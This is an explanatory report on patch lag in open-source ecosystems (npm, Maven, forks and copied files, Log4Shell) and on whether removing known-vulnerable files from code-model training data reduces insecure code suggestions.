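# Unpatched open-source code and the security of code models: how long known vulnerabilities persist, and whether removing them from training data helps

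## How a security fix spreads and how a code model learns from open-source code

Open-source software is software whose source code anyone may read, copy and change. Developers who need to unpack an archive or query a database often use an existing open-source library instead of writing their own. When a researcher finds a security flaw in such a library, the maintainers publish a corrected version. But other projects that already contain the old code stay vulnerable until somebody applies the fix to each of them, and many never receive it.

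Code models, the language models behind programming assistants such as GitHub Copilot, learn from the same public projects. Their training data therefore includes files with security flaws that the maintainers have long since fixed. An obvious proposal is to find and remove those files before training (*filtering*), in the hope that the model will suggest insecure code less often. Judging this proposal requires some knowledge of how fixes spread between projects and how a model learns from text.

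### CVE, CWE and CVSS

A flaw becomes a *known vulnerability* when someone discloses it publicly, usually under a CVE number. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) glossary entry *Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE)* describes CVE as a catalogue with one record for each vulnerability. The catalogue is growing very fast. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*, the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 entries for 2026 by 13 November, while the tracker CVE.ICU had 48,150 for the whole of 2025. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of the increase to people searching code with AI. Each new entry can mean that an old file, perhaps one already in a training set, now has a known flaw.

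A CVE record describes one flaw in one product. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) lists the types of mistake that cause such flaws; SQL injection, for instance, is CWE-89. MITRE, which maintains the list, defines a weakness in its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* as an underlying condition that can lead to vulnerabilities in many products, and a vulnerability as a specific instance of one or more weaknesses in a specific product. One CWE entry can therefore apply to many CVE records. It can also apply to code that has no CVE record, because nobody has examined the code or nobody uses it enough to care.

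The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates severity from 0 to 10. In its current versions, a score from 7.0 to 8.9 is "high" and a score of 9.0 or above is "critical". According to *Vulnerability Metrics*, published by NIST, the US standards institute that runs the National Vulnerability Database, CVSS does not measure risk. For example, a critical flaw in a function that no program calls endangers nobody. NIST used to aim to analyse every CVE, but submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025. Since 15 April 2026, its staff have promptly added details only to records that meet certain priority criteria (NIST, 2026). Researchers who select vulnerabilities by severity score or CWE label will therefore find that more of the recent records have only the submitter's annotations, or none.

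### The dates in the life of one flaw

An invented Python library, `ledgerlib`, stores accounts in a database. One of its files, `accounts.py`, builds a query unsafely.

| Date | Event | Patch lag |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March 2021 | A developer commits `accounts.py` with the unsafe query | None: nobody knows of the flaw |
| 8 January 2024 | A researcher discloses the flaw, which receives a CVE number | None: no fix exists |
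| 15 January 2024 | The maintainers merge a fix commit | Clock starts for forks and copies |
| 14 February 2024 | The maintainers release version 2.3.1, which contains the fix | Clock starts for dependents |
| 13 June 2024 | A web shop that depends on `ledgerlib` upgrades | 120 days |
| 14 January 2025 | A fork of `ledgerlib` merges the fix | 365 days |
| No date yet | A payroll program still holds a pasted copy of the old `accounts.py` | Still running |

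*Patch lag* is the time between the publication of a fix and its arrival in a project that contains the flawed code. It excludes the almost three years before disclosure, which may also have been dangerous, and the week the maintainers needed to write the fix, because no fix had been published yet.

"Publication" is slightly ambiguous here because a fix can be committed before it is released. The maintainer of a fork can take a commit on the day it appears, but the web shop installs released packages, so it could not get the fix before 14 February. A study that counted the web shop's delay from disclosure would report 157 days instead of 120 for the same behaviour, so two studies may disagree because they count from different dates.

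The gap between commit and release can be long. *Lags in the Release, Adoption, and Propagation of npm Vulnerability Fixes* (Chinthanet, Kula and colleagues, 2019) describes a flaw in socket.io, a JavaScript library for network communication. Its maintainers merged the fix on 27 April 2012 and released it on 25 July, 89 days later. Releases also usually combine the fix with other changes. Across 231 JavaScript package releases that contained a vulnerability fix, the median fix was 10 lines of code and the median release was 219, so a project that adopts the release to get the fix must also accept the other changes, which may break something.

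### Dependents, forks and pasted files

The web shop has a *declared dependency*. Its repository contains a manifest, a short file with a line such as `ledgerlib==2.3.0`, instead of the library's code, and a package manager downloads that version. Because the manifest records the name and version, automatic tools can compare them with a vulnerability database and propose an upgrade, though developers may still take months to accept it.

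A *fork* is a separately maintained copy of a whole project, normally with its history. *Did You Forkget It?* (Lefeuvre, Reux et al., 2025) distinguishes hard forks, which take a project in a new direction, from social forks, which contributors create to propose a change and then mostly abandon. Its example of a hard fork is PANDA, a program-analysis platform that split off from the machine emulator QEMU and developed separately for over a decade. QEMU's developers fixed a high-severity flaw, CVE-2019-13164, but PANDA had inherited the flaw and never adopted the fix. Database tools missed this because they searched only the history of the repository named in the CVE record, which does not contain PANDA's later commits.

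The payroll program has a *vendored copy*, which is a set of third-party files placed inside the project with no declaration. This is the hardest case to track. He, Mockus and colleagues (2026) give the example of PointCloudLibrary in *File-Level Copying Is an Implicit Dependency in Open Source*. Its developers had copied code from the compression library zlib, and a known flaw, CVE-2016-9840, stayed in the copied code for nearly nine years. The copy had no manifest entry or version number, so no dependency scanner could connect it to the warning. A flaw that has been fixed in the original but remains in a copy is called an *orphan vulnerability*.

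Researchers can trace a file by its content. The version-control system git calls each version of a file's content a *blob* and computes a short fingerprint, or hash, from it. Identical files have the same hash in every project, and changing one character produces a different hash. In *Cracks in The Stack*, Jahanshahi and Mockus (2025) use these hashes to search training data for vulnerable code. If a commit message indicates that the change repairs a vulnerability, they treat the blob it replaced as vulnerable and look for that blob's hash in the dataset. *Tracing Vulnerable Code Lineage* (2021) lists a single vulnerable blob from the compression library LZ4 in 36,284 projects, many of them apparently old forks, compared with 12,042 projects that have a repaired version.

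Suppose someone assembles a training set on 1 April 2024 by downloading all these repositories. The `ledgerlib` repository supplies the repaired `accounts.py`, while the fork and the payroll program supply the old one. The web shop still runs the vulnerable version, but its repository supplies only a line in a manifest. Its slow upgrading hurts its customers, but the old code enters the data through forks and pasted files. Many dataset builders also apply *near-deduplication*, which keeps only one file from each group of almost identical files, and that file may be the flawed version.

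If the download had taken place in 2022, every copy of the file would have contained the flaw, and no filter based on CVE records could have caught it. Two years later, the same file in the unchanged dataset would have counted as known-vulnerable.

### How a code model learns

A language model handles text as tokens, short pieces such as a word, part of a word or a bracket. During training it receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so as to raise the probability of the token that really did come next. Over a text of tokens x₁, x₂, … the quantity to minimise is

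L = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

This formula has no term for whether the code works or is safe. Suppose that in some context a fraction q of the training examples continue insecurely and the rest securely, and that nothing earlier in the text distinguishes the two. If the model gives the insecure continuation probability p, its average loss is −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p). This is lowest when p = q, meaning that the model gives insecure code a probability equal to its share of the training examples.

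A code model can learn both careful and careless ways of doing the same thing, and the code earlier in the text usually helps determine which one it writes. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's model Codex, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) gave the model prompts containing examples with subtle bugs. Codex wrote worse code after those than after correct examples, even when the prompt included an instruction to write correct code, and the gap grew with the size of the model.

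Training usually starts with *pretraining*, a very large round on general data, followed by *fine-tuning*, a smaller round on selected data. Codex began as GPT-3, a model pretrained mainly on ordinary text, and its developers fine-tuned it on 159 GB of Python files from 54 million GitHub repositories. They had removed files that looked machine-generated or had very long lines, but had not screened for security. Filtering the fine-tuning data does not undo what the model learned in pretraining, and results from a filtering experiment on one round may not apply to the other.

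### A flawed file and an insecure habit

Here is the unsafe function from `ledgerlib`, followed by one from an unrelated student project.

```python
# ledgerlib/accounts.py, before the fix. Has a CVE number.
def find_account(db, name):
    return db.execute(
        "SELECT * FROM accounts WHERE name = '" + name + "'")
```

```python
# library_homework/books.py. No CVE number, never corrected.
def find_book(conn, title):
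    return conn.execute(
        "SELECT * FROM books WHERE title = '" + title + "'")
```

Both functions paste the user's input straight into a database command. Anyone who enters `' OR '1'='1` as a name makes the condition always true and gets every account back. The fix is to write `name = ?` in the command and pass the input separately, so the database never treats the input as part of the command.

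The old version of `accounts.py` is a *known-vulnerable snapshot*, a version of a file with a known vulnerability that a later version fixes. Building commands by joining strings is an *insecure pattern*, a recurring way of writing code that creates a weakness whether or not any instance has a CVE number. A filter that works from CVE records and fix commits removes `accounts.py` but leaves `books.py`. Under the next-token formula, training on `books.py` has much the same effect on the model as training on `accounts.py`.

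The effect of removing known-vulnerable code depends on how many of the unsafe examples it contains. In a hypothetical training set, a program builds a query from user input in 1,000 places, unsafely joining strings in 700 and using a safe method in 300. If 20 of the 700 are in known-vulnerable snapshots, removing them leaves 680 unsafe examples out of 980, which lowers the unsafe share from 70% to 69.4%. Replacing the 20 with their fixed versions, as Jahanshahi and Mockus would prefer, lowers it to 68%. If the snapshots contained 600 of the 700, removal would lower it to 25%. A real model doesn't simply reproduce the frequencies in its training data, but the arithmetic explains why a filter can remove every file on its list and barely change what the model writes.

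The same filter could do better against another harm, a model reproducing flawed code from its training data. *Exposure* means whether, and how often, a piece of code occurred in that data. A file with thousands of copies has high exposure, and a model might learn it well enough to reproduce it, flaw included. Removing all the copies would remove the source of that particular text.

One could instead filter by pattern, using a *static analyser*, a tool that flags likely flaws by examining code without running it. A suitable rule would catch both `find_account` and `find_book`. It would miss vulnerabilities that do not fit simple patterns, and Jahanshahi and Mockus point out that there are many of these. A forgotten permission check, for example, may look like ordinary code until someone publishes the fix. Each kind of filter therefore catches some vulnerabilities that the other misses.

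The two also depend on different assumptions about what a model does. Jahanshahi and Mockus liken generated code to copied code whose origin has become obscure, and if that is right, snapshots are the natural target. But they also describe how flaws spread between human projects without any copying, when developers pick up a technique in one place and use it in another. If models learn more in this way, the target has to be the flawed technique rather than particular snapshots.

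### The Codex paper and "bad habits"

The idea that models trained on insecure code will suggest insecure code goes back at least to the Codex paper. In an appendix on security, Chen and colleagues reasoned that public code contains insecure code, so a model trained on large amounts of it could pick up "bad habits". They called this a simple mental model.

"Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code" reports a test in which Codex models of various sizes were given five prompts for code that sets up encryption, yielding about 30,000 samples. A sample counted as clearly insecure if it created an RSA key shorter than 2,048 bits or used the AES cipher in ECB mode, a setting that cryptographers agree programs should generally avoid. Models of every size frequently produced such code. The paper reports no robust trend across a tenfold range of sizes and concludes that it was unclear whether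 larger models were improving.

Codex's error rates don't indicate how often current models make the same mistakes, because current models are far more capable and go through further kinds of training. The 2021 experiment was also narrow. It measured one insecure pattern, weak encryption settings, and did not involve a known-vulnerable snapshot. More importantly, it never varied the training data. If Codex had learned weak settings from GitHub, we would expect it to produce them often, but confirming that this was the cause would require training the same model with and without the insecure examples and comparing the results.

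Chen and colleagues suggested either removing buggy or insecure code from the pretraining data or labelling the data by quality and asking the model for "high quality" code, but they tested neither approach. Four years later, Jahanshahi and Mockus still only assumed, though reasonably, that at least part of the buggy code models produce comes from buggy files in the training data.

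## How long packages keep using vulnerable versions of their dependencies

Declared dependencies should be relatively easy to update, because automatic tools can spot the old version and propose the upgrade. Vulnerable code pasted into a project lacks this advantage, so there is little reason to expect it to be fixed any sooner.

A fix goes through four stages. Someone writes it, the maintainers release it, packages that depend directly on the library adopt the release, and packages further down the chain then adopt new versions of those packages. Researchers have timed all four stages, mostly in npm, the JavaScript registry, and in Maven, the build system and package collection for Java. Their results range from a median of zero days to several years. Much of this variation comes from differences in method, especially in how the studies treat packages that never update.

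### Packages that never update

Suppose ten packages depend on a library when its fix comes out. Four update, on days 10, 20, 30 and 40, and the other six are still vulnerable when the study ends on day 365. The median delay among the four that updated is 25 days. Because this median excludes the six that had not updated, reporting it alone would make it seem that most of the packages were safe within a month.

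The delays for the six remaining packages are *censored*, meaning that each lasted at least 365 days but its full length is unknown. Counting each as 365 days gives a lower bound of 229 days on the mean delay for the whole group.

The usual remedy is survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. The Kaplan–Meier estimator gives the share of packages still vulnerable at time t as

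S(t) = ∏ (1 − dᵢ / nᵢ), taken over all update days tᵢ ≤ t

where dᵢ is the number of packages that update on day tᵢ and nᵢ is the number still vulnerable, and still under observation, just before. For the ten packages this gives 9/10 × 8/9 × 7/8 × 6/7 = 0.6. The share never falls to one half, so the study can't report a median, only that it exceeds 365 days.

Simple counting also gives 60%. The estimator becomes useful when researchers lose track of some packages early. Suppose two of the six packages that did not update disappear from public view on day 25.

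| Day | Vulnerable and observed just before | Updates | Estimated share still vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 90% |
| 20 | 9 | 1 | 80% |
| 30 | 6 | 1 | 67% |
| 40 | 5 | 1 | 53% |

The estimate includes the two packages until they disappeared. It assumes they would then have updated at the same rate as the other packages, which is doubtful if they disappeared because their owners abandoned them.

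### From the flaw to the released fix

Robinson, Ikram and colleagues (2026), in *Original Sin of npm*, applied this estimator to about 1,500 known vulnerabilities in npm packages. Half of the flaws had a fix within 4 years and 11 months of the first vulnerable version's release, and half were public within 5 years and 11 months. The public did not know of the flaws for most of that time, so these figures do not measure patch lag.

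Around publication the order of events is more reassuring. Some 83% of the flaws had a fix before they became public, about 10% got one afterwards and 7% had none yet. The median fix came 19 days before publication. (The two medians above are a year apart because the flaw in the middle of one ranking need not be in the middle of the other.)

Maven looks much the same. *Tracing Vulnerabilities in Maven* (Yang-Smith and Abdellatif, 2025) found that maintainers patched 81.6% of 3,362 vulnerabilities before they were published, patched 12.8% afterwards, and left 5.6% unpatched, although one passage of the paper swaps the last two figures. Python may be worse, since *Chasing the Clock* (2025) cites an analysis of PyPI, the Python registry, in which 41% of fixes came only after disclosure.

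Fixes often come before public disclosure because people who find a flaw normally tell the maintainers privately, and the flaw is announced publicly only once a fixed version is ready. A short delay between disclosure and fix therefore tells us little about how fast maintainers work, because they may have had the report for months.

When a flaw is published before its fix, users have no fixed version to upgrade to. Hasan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation*, reconstructed the order of events for 593 Maven vulnerabilities. In 106 cases, the National Vulnerability Database listed the flaw before a fixed release existed. The median wait for a fix to a high-severity flaw was between 54 and 62 days across three situations, which differed in which other events had already happened. For medium-severity flaws, the wait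 was little more than half as long in two of those situations and about ten days longer in the third. Yang-Smith and Abdellatif, by contrast, found that among flaws published before their patch, the mean time to a patch fell from 151 days for low severity to 78 for critical.

### Version ranges in npm

An npm manifest can specify one exact version of a dependency or a range of versions. `1.2.3` accepts only that version. `~1.2.3` also accepts later patch releases such as 1.2.4, which by convention contain only bug fixes. `^1.2.3` also accepts minor releases such as 1.3.0, which add compatible features, and `>=1.2.3` accepts everything newer, including major releases such as 2.0.0 that may break existing code. If the range includes the fixed version, a fresh installation gets the fix without any work by the package's maintainers.

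A project that automatically accepts only patch releases will miss about a third of all fixes until someone updates the dependency manually. In a sample of 231 fixes, Chinthanet and colleagues found 64.5% in patch releases, 28% in minor releases and 7% in major ones. The web framework connect, for example, shipped a fix in version 2.0.0, a major release that also removed existing functions, 53 days after the fix was written.

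Chinthanet and colleagues then followed fixes through the npm registry. From 2,373 vulnerability reports, they identified 1,290 releases that fixed vulnerabilities and looked for their effects in a network of 1,553,325 npm releases. The delays they report are based on a smaller set of 617 reports and 416,582 downstream packages that adopted a fix. The table gives the median delay in days for each step along the chain. The rows are not cumulative.

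| Steps from the repaired package | High severity | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91 | 194 | 123 |
| 2 | 103 | 193 | 127 |
| 3 | 88 | 151 | 98 |
| 4 or more | 94 | 116 | 94 |

Fixes for high-severity vulnerabilities moved fastest through the first three steps. But medium-severity fixes took longer than low-severity ones at every step, so developers were not prioritizing strictly by severity.

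In *Dependency Practices for Vulnerability Mitigation*, Javan Jafari, Costa and colleagues (2023) compared how long maintainers take to release a fix with how long dependent packages take to adopt it. They studied 458 npm vulnerabilities and 201,027 packages that had installed a vulnerable version. Fixes came out 1.17 days after disclosure on average, and only four took longer than a day. Dependent packages took 192.5 days on average to adopt a fix, and longer when the vulnerability was less severe. The researchers conclude that slow adoption, rather than slow fixing, keeps packages exposed.

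That conclusion is right about the period after disclosure, but hardly any packages had a delay near the average of 192 days. Most either got the fix at once or went without it for a very long time. The median adoption delay was zero at every severity level, while 74,909 packages had still not adopted the fix when the data ended in January 2020. The researchers counted the time up to that date as those packages' delay. Only 546 packages adopted a fix between two days and two weeks after its release.

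One study of npm reports a median lag of zero and another reports three to six months because they count repairs differently. If a package declares `^1.2.0` and version 1.2.1 contains the fix, Javan Jafari and colleagues count the package as repaired on the day 1.2.1 is released, because the package manager would then install that version. Chinthanet and colleagues count it as vulnerable until its maintainers edit the manifest, because the lower end of the range is still a vulnerable version. Neither method measures what is running on servers, where a lock file (a record of the exact versions installed earlier) can keep the old version in place even though the range allows the new one.

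Packages also fall behind on dependency updates for reasons unrelated to security. Of 2,937 packages whose dependency was fixed in a patch release, only 21% could get the fix through a patch-level upgrade. Because they had skipped earlier upgrades, 37% had to move up at least one minor version and 22% a major version. The other 20% dropped the dependency. When the fix came in a major release, more than half of packages dropped the dependency, which ends the exposure but isn't recorded as an upgrade.

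Javan Jafari and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish packages that adopt fixes quickly from those that adopt them slowly. A narrow version range was the strongest predictor of slow adoption, followed by the age of the package. Frequent releases helped, but only up to about one every four months, perhaps because that rate is enough to separate maintained packages from abandoned ones. An abandoned npm package can still receive fixes automatically if it accepts a wide range of dependency versions, but one that requires an exact vulnerable version will keep the flaw until somebody takes over the package.

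### Pinned versions in Maven

Java developers rarely use version ranges. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Persistence of Open-Source Vulnerabilities in Maven Ecosystem*, found that 99% of Maven dependency declarations name a single preferred version. This caution is reasonable because Java libraries often break compatibility in releases that are supposed to preserve it, but it means somebody must edit the manifest to get a fix.

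Yang-Smith and Abdellatif found that direct dependents took a median of 151 days to respond when a patch already existed at the time the vulnerability was published, and 249 days when the vulnerability was published before the patch. About a third had adopted the patch before the vulnerability was public. These figures cover only dependents that updated. The study also measured response times up to a dependent's last vulnerable release instead of its first safe one, so the actual waits were somewhat longer.

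Hasan and colleagues studied what prompts projects to adopt a fix. They found 44,450 cases in which a project depended on a vulnerable version, and could determine when the project adopted the fix in 1,677 of them, less than 4%. In that group, which may be unusual, the median time from the fix's release to its adoption was 86 days, and 85% of adoptions came after the vulnerability was disclosed.

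Disclosure of a vulnerability seldom triggered the upgrade that fixed it. Of the 171 upgrade proposals and issues that the researchers read, only 12 mentioned the vulnerability. In the most common sequence, a median of 105 days passed between disclosure and the first proposal, and the project merged the upgrade on the day it was proposed. Developers got the fix when they next happened to upgrade, rather than spending those months testing a difficult change.

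Automation makes a large difference to how quickly projects upgrade, and the type of automation matters. Dependabot, GitHub's upgrade bot, can propose an upgrade whenever a new version appears, or only after a security notice. The median delay was 10 days in projects that had configured the first option, 73 days where the researchers saw signs of the second, and 111 days where they saw no Dependabot at all. Some of that gap must reflect differences between teams that configure such a tool and teams that don't. A person also still has to accept each proposal, and even with regular version proposals, 31% of the upgrades came more than 90 days after the release.

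Sonatype's *Unnecessary Risk* (2025) analyses download logs from Maven Central, which the company runs, and reports that about 95% of the vulnerable components downloaded already had a safer version. Its most extreme example is version 2.6 of the utility library commons-lang. A fix for one flaw came out in July 2025, but only in the 3.x series, which is incompatible with 2.6. Over the next few months the vulnerable version accounted for 99.88% of downloads. Waiting may be sensible, because a team on 2.6 would have to rewrite part of its program to fix a flaw whose worst effect is a crash. Sonatype sells tools for managing dependencies, so it has an interest in calling such downloads unnecessary.

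Datadog's *State of DevSecOps* reports exploitable vulnerabilities in 40% of services written in Rust, whose package manager is Cargo, compared with 47% for .NET and 59% for Java. These percentages are a snapshot, so they don't show how long each service had been vulnerable.

### Chains of dependencies

Suppose the example web shop gets `ledgerlib` only through a billing package, and both manifests name exact versions. When the fixed `ledgerlib` comes out, the billing package must adopt it and publish a new release. Then the shop's developers, who may never have heard of `ledgerlib`, must adopt that release.

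*Out of Sight, Still at Risk* (Przymus, Fejzer and colleagues, 2025) measured how delays grow along chains of dependencies in about 132,000 Maven projects. The median time to a fix was 65 days for the flawed package itself, 140 days for its direct dependents, 334 days one level further down and 676 days at level five. At level ten it was 1,822 days, or about five years. Each level adds roughly six months. No single level was especially slow, and a package typically took about 40 days to go from its last affected release to a clean one. The delays add up because each package can be fixed only after the one it depends on.

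The absolute numbers are probably too high because the researchers discarded cases in which the fix came before the vulnerability appeared, and these likely include some of the quickest. Discarding these cases and projects with out-of-order version numbers reduced the dataset from 211,369 projects to 132,235.

Zhang and colleagues traced every path from a vulnerable library to an affected package and identified the first package on each path that failed to pass the fix along. That package was a direct dependent of the library on 35% of the paths, while all the packages further along, up to 15 levels down, together accounted for 37%. Getting direct dependents to upgrade therefore helps far more than their number would suggest.

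The web shop does not have to wait, since a Maven project can override the version of an indirect dependency. But this takes more knowledge than most teams have. Among nearly 296,000 manifests that overrode the version of a library with known flaws, only 14% avoided all of them, and 72% avoided some while introducing others. An override also applies only to the project that declares it, so packages that depend on that project don't benefit.

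All these counts treat a project as vulnerable if any of its dependencies is. *On the Effect of Transitivity and Granularity on Vulnerability Propagation* (2023) contrasts this with method-level analysis, which checks whether the project's own code can reach the flawed function. Many projects at the far end of a long dependency chain never call that function, so although their measured lag is long, their developers lose little by ignoring it.

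### Log4Shell, 2021 to 2025

Log4Shell is a flaw in Log4j, a very widely used Java logging library. It let attackers run their own code on a remote machine and received the maximum severity score of 10. Few flaws have given developers a stronger reason to upgrade promptly.

The maintainers of Log4j fixed the Log4Shell flaw quickly. According to *Unraveling Log4Shell* (2025), an engineer at Alibaba found it on 24 November 2021. The maintainers were working on a fix by 29 November, changed the code on 5 December and published a new release the next day.

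But the first repaired release, version 2.15.0, still had a related flaw with a severity score of 9.0. Version 2.17.0 followed on 17 December and also turned out to have a flaw, rated 6.6. A team that upgraded at once had to upgrade again within days. A study's count of "safe" packages also depends on which of these versions it treats as the first safe one.

Incomplete fixes also occur in software other than Log4j. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, examined 529 vulnerabilities in software for building and running language models. Of these, 300 had a patch, but the patch did not work for 8% of them, and 34 vulnerabilities recurred as a result. Studies of update lag usually measure the time until a package adopts the first release with a fix, so they count as safe some packages that may still be vulnerable.

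Two studies of how quickly Java packages were updated after Log4Shell appear to contradict each other. Tanaka, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025) report in *Mining for Lags in Updating Critical Security Threats* that 73% of packages moved to Log4j 2.17.0 or later within three months and 95% within a year. Zhang and colleagues found that 65% of affected libraries were still vulnerable after three months, and that this share took 308 days to fall to half.

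The two figures differ mainly for the reason shown in the example of the ten packages. Tanaka and colleagues started from 10,650 packages that used Log4j, but calculated their percentages from only the 2,210 that they saw switch from an older version to 2.17.0 or later. This left out every package that never switched. (The other 8,440 didn't necessarily stay vulnerable, since some may have started with a safe version.) Zhang and colleagues included packages that never updated. They also counted indirect dependents, which update more slowly, and treated a library as affected for as long as its latest version was, even if it had been abandoned and nobody used it any more. As a measure of safety, the 95% is far too optimistic, and the 50% is probably somewhat too pessimistic.

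Abandoned libraries can't be the whole explanation. Zhang and colleagues also examined the Java projects on GitHub with at least 20 stars, a rough sign of popularity. Fifteen months after disclosure, 392 of the 973 that used Log4j still had a vulnerable version. Developers were also publishing new library versions that contained the flaw, and in 94% of these it came through an indirect dependency. The researchers then simulated such packages replacing their exact dependency versions with version ranges that had passed compatibility checks. With that change, about 90% of the vulnerable library versions published after the disclosure would not have contained the flaw.

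The vulnerable share of Log4j downloads fell between 2022 and 2025. HEAL Security's *Over 40% of Log4j Downloads Are Vulnerable Versions of the Software* (2022) cites Sonatype's figure of 41% for February and March 2022, which counts every version before 2.15.0 as vulnerable. By 2025, Sonatype put the share at 13% of nearly 300 million downloads. It was 8% in France and Brazil, but 28% in China and 29% in India. These figures count downloads rather than installations. One automated build system may download the same old file thousands of times, and security researchers download vulnerable versions on purpose, so the 40 million vulnerable downloads in 2025 could come from a much smaller number of programs.

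*Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) cites measurements of internet traffic in which attempts to exploit Log4Shell continued from 2021 to 2025, so attackers evidently still thought it worth looking for vulnerable programs.

### The surge of newly found flaws in 2026

All of this describes a period when people found most of the flaws. The number of new CVE entries has roughly doubled in 2026, and VulnCheck attributes the increase mostly to AI.

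The number of unpatched flaws can grow because more are discovered, even if each is fixed as quickly as before. In a steady state, this number equals the rate at which new flaws are discovered multiplied by the average time each stays unpatched. If two flaws a week are discovered in a company's dependencies and each stays unpatched for 12 weeks, the company has 24 unpatched flaws at any moment. If four a week are discovered, it has 48, although each still stays unpatched for 12 weeks.

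CVE totals can't be used to determine whether the lag itself has grown, because they include commercial products and count flaws reported, not flaws fixed. Maintainers who receive twice as many reports may take longer to fix each flaw, or the AI tools that find the flaws may also help write the patches. Measuring any change in the lag would require monthly counts of reports and fixes for the same set of open-source packages, along with the dates when dependents upgraded. The newest lag studies don't use recent enough data. Hasan and colleagues published theirs in October 2026 but used a vulnerability dataset from 2023, and Robinson and colleagues drew their packages from a September 2023 snapshot.

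If Hasan and colleagues are right that most upgrades follow a routine, the surge may not change dependents' behaviour much. A single upgrade can remove several flaws, so doubling the number of flaws doesn't necessarily double the work. A team that upgrades every three months can keep doing so, but between upgrades it will run versions with more publicly known flaws than before.

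## Vulnerable code that survives in forks and copied files

Dependency scanners miss library files that developers have pasted into a repository, because no manifest lists them. Maintainers could still check these files by hand if developers recorded where they came from, but developers rarely do.

He and colleagues measured how often developers record where copied files came from. In a random 0.1% sample of public commits, they found 690,500 events in which a file that already existed in one project appeared in another. Only 4.3% came with a pointer to the origin, such as a web address in the commit message, and only 2.0% with one that identified a version. These figures slightly understate how often developers document deliberate copying, since 29% of the events were probably not deliberate (two people may run the same code generator, for example). But even for vendored libraries, which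 developers do copy deliberately, only about 10% had a pointer to the origin and 2.3% had a version. A maintainer who hears of a flaw in `ledgerlib` 2.3.0 has to compare the code itself to find out whether an unlabelled copy contains it.

When developers copied vendored libraries, the median age of the code was 107 days, and 31% of the copies were more than a year old, so a developer can easily copy a flaw that the original maintainers have already fixed. In 70% of the vendoring commits that included a reason, developers were bypassing an original project that was broken, slow or unresponsive. Developers who then change the library themselves can't simply overwrite it with the next release.

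Vulnerable copies can also go unnoticed in package registries. npm has no official way to fork a package, so a developer who wants to alter one must download it and republish it under a new name. *What the Fork?* (Wyss, De Carli and Davidson, 2022) describes one such package, `@evocateur/npm-registry-fetch`, a clone of version 3.9.1 of `npm-registry-fetch`. That version could write passwords into log files. The original's maintainers fixed the flaw in version 4.0.5, but two later updates to the clone did not fix it. The vulnerability database lists the flaw under the original's name, so `npm audit` doesn't warn about the clone. Java has a similar problem with "shading", which Dietrich, Rasheed and Jordan (2023) describe as copying a component's code into a package and moving it to a different namespace.

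### Tracing copies in World of Code

Researchers can still find copies by searching for their content. World of Code is a research collection of nearly all public git repositories, with about 173 million of them by late 2021. Its lookup tables connect each blob to the commits that contain it, and each commit to its projects. Reid, Jahanshahi and Mockus, in *The Extent of Orphan Vulnerabilities from Code Reuse in Open Source Software* (2022), used these tables to build a search tool. For the flaw in `ledgerlib`, the search would work like this:

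1. Start from the commit that fixed `accounts.py` and note which blob it replaced and which it added.
2. Follow the file's history backwards to collect every earlier blob, and treat these as vulnerable. Follow it forwards to collect every later blob, and treat these as fixed.
3. Look up every commit that contains a vulnerable blob, and every project that contains one of those commits.
4. Compare the newest version of the file in each project with the two lists.

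If the newest version is on neither list, somebody has changed the file, but the search can't show whether the change removed the flaw. The table gives the number of projects in each category for three of the flaws that Reid and colleagues traced in 2021. Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, let attackers read protected information from servers. The libpng flaw is in a very widely copied library for PNG images.

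| Flaw | Fixed in original | Still vulnerable | Repaired | Changed, status unknown | File removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL, CVE-2021-3449 | March 2021 | 1,614 | 11 | 1,079 | 253 |
| OpenSSL, Heartbleed | April 2014 | 121 | 3,156 | 211 | Not reported |
| libpng, CVE-2017-12652 | August 2017 | 63,441 | 458 | 20,274 | 28,376 |

The researchers opened the first ten libpng projects in the "unknown" column and found that eight had fixed the flaw and two had not. If that ratio held throughout, about 16,000 more projects would count as repaired, but ten projects are far too few to rely on.

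Exact matching misses many copies. Suppose the developer of the payroll program added a comment at the top of `accounts.py` before committing it for the first time. The file would have a new hash, and the search would miss the project. It would also miss a single function pasted into a larger file. Jahanshahi, Reid and Mockus (2024), in *Beyond Dependencies*, therefore treat their count of copied files as a lower bound. They also found that at least half of the copied files came from small and medium-sized projects. Security researchers probably examine such projects less often, and a search that starts from CVE records can't trace a flaw that nobody has reported.

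The search can also overcount, though this error is smaller. Some early versions of a file may predate the flaw, but the search counts them as vulnerable unless the commit that introduced it is known. The researchers knew that commit for CVE-2021-3449 and searched for only 56 versions, but for libpng they searched for all 951 earlier versions. This seems to have had little effect on the results, because when they inspected 88 of the matching projects by hand, only six no longer had the flaw, and all six had fixed or deleted the file after World of Code last collected it.

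Measuring a delay also requires knowing which project had the code first. Jahanshahi and colleagues treat the project with the earliest commit of a blob as its source, but commit dates can be wrong, and the real source may be missing from the collection. A method by He and colleagues instead scores candidate projects on several signals, including age, popularity and how closely the project owner's name matches the commit author's. They checked 502 of the results and found 89.5% correct.

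### How many copies get repaired

He and colleagues then searched all of World of Code for copies of known-vulnerable files. They started from a dataset that links 15,732 CVE records to the commits that fixed them, and found 17,314 other commits that had copied one of the blobs those fixes replaced. Some of the copies were made before anyone disclosed the flaw, so many of the developers who made them may have had no way of knowing about it.

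Most of the flaws were serious. Of the 13,418 commits with severity data, 80% involved a flaw with a CVSS score of 7.0 or more, and 37% involved one with a score of 9.0 or more.

| Kind of copy | Commits | Median CVSS score | Exact fixed file later appeared | Vulnerable file later changed | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendored library | 15,163 | 7.5 | 44.2% | 83.3% | 677 days |
| Fork or synchronised copy | 1,751 | 7.5 | 70.8% | 86.5% | 508 days |
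| Other | 400 | 6.8 | 62.8% | 84.5% | 267 days |
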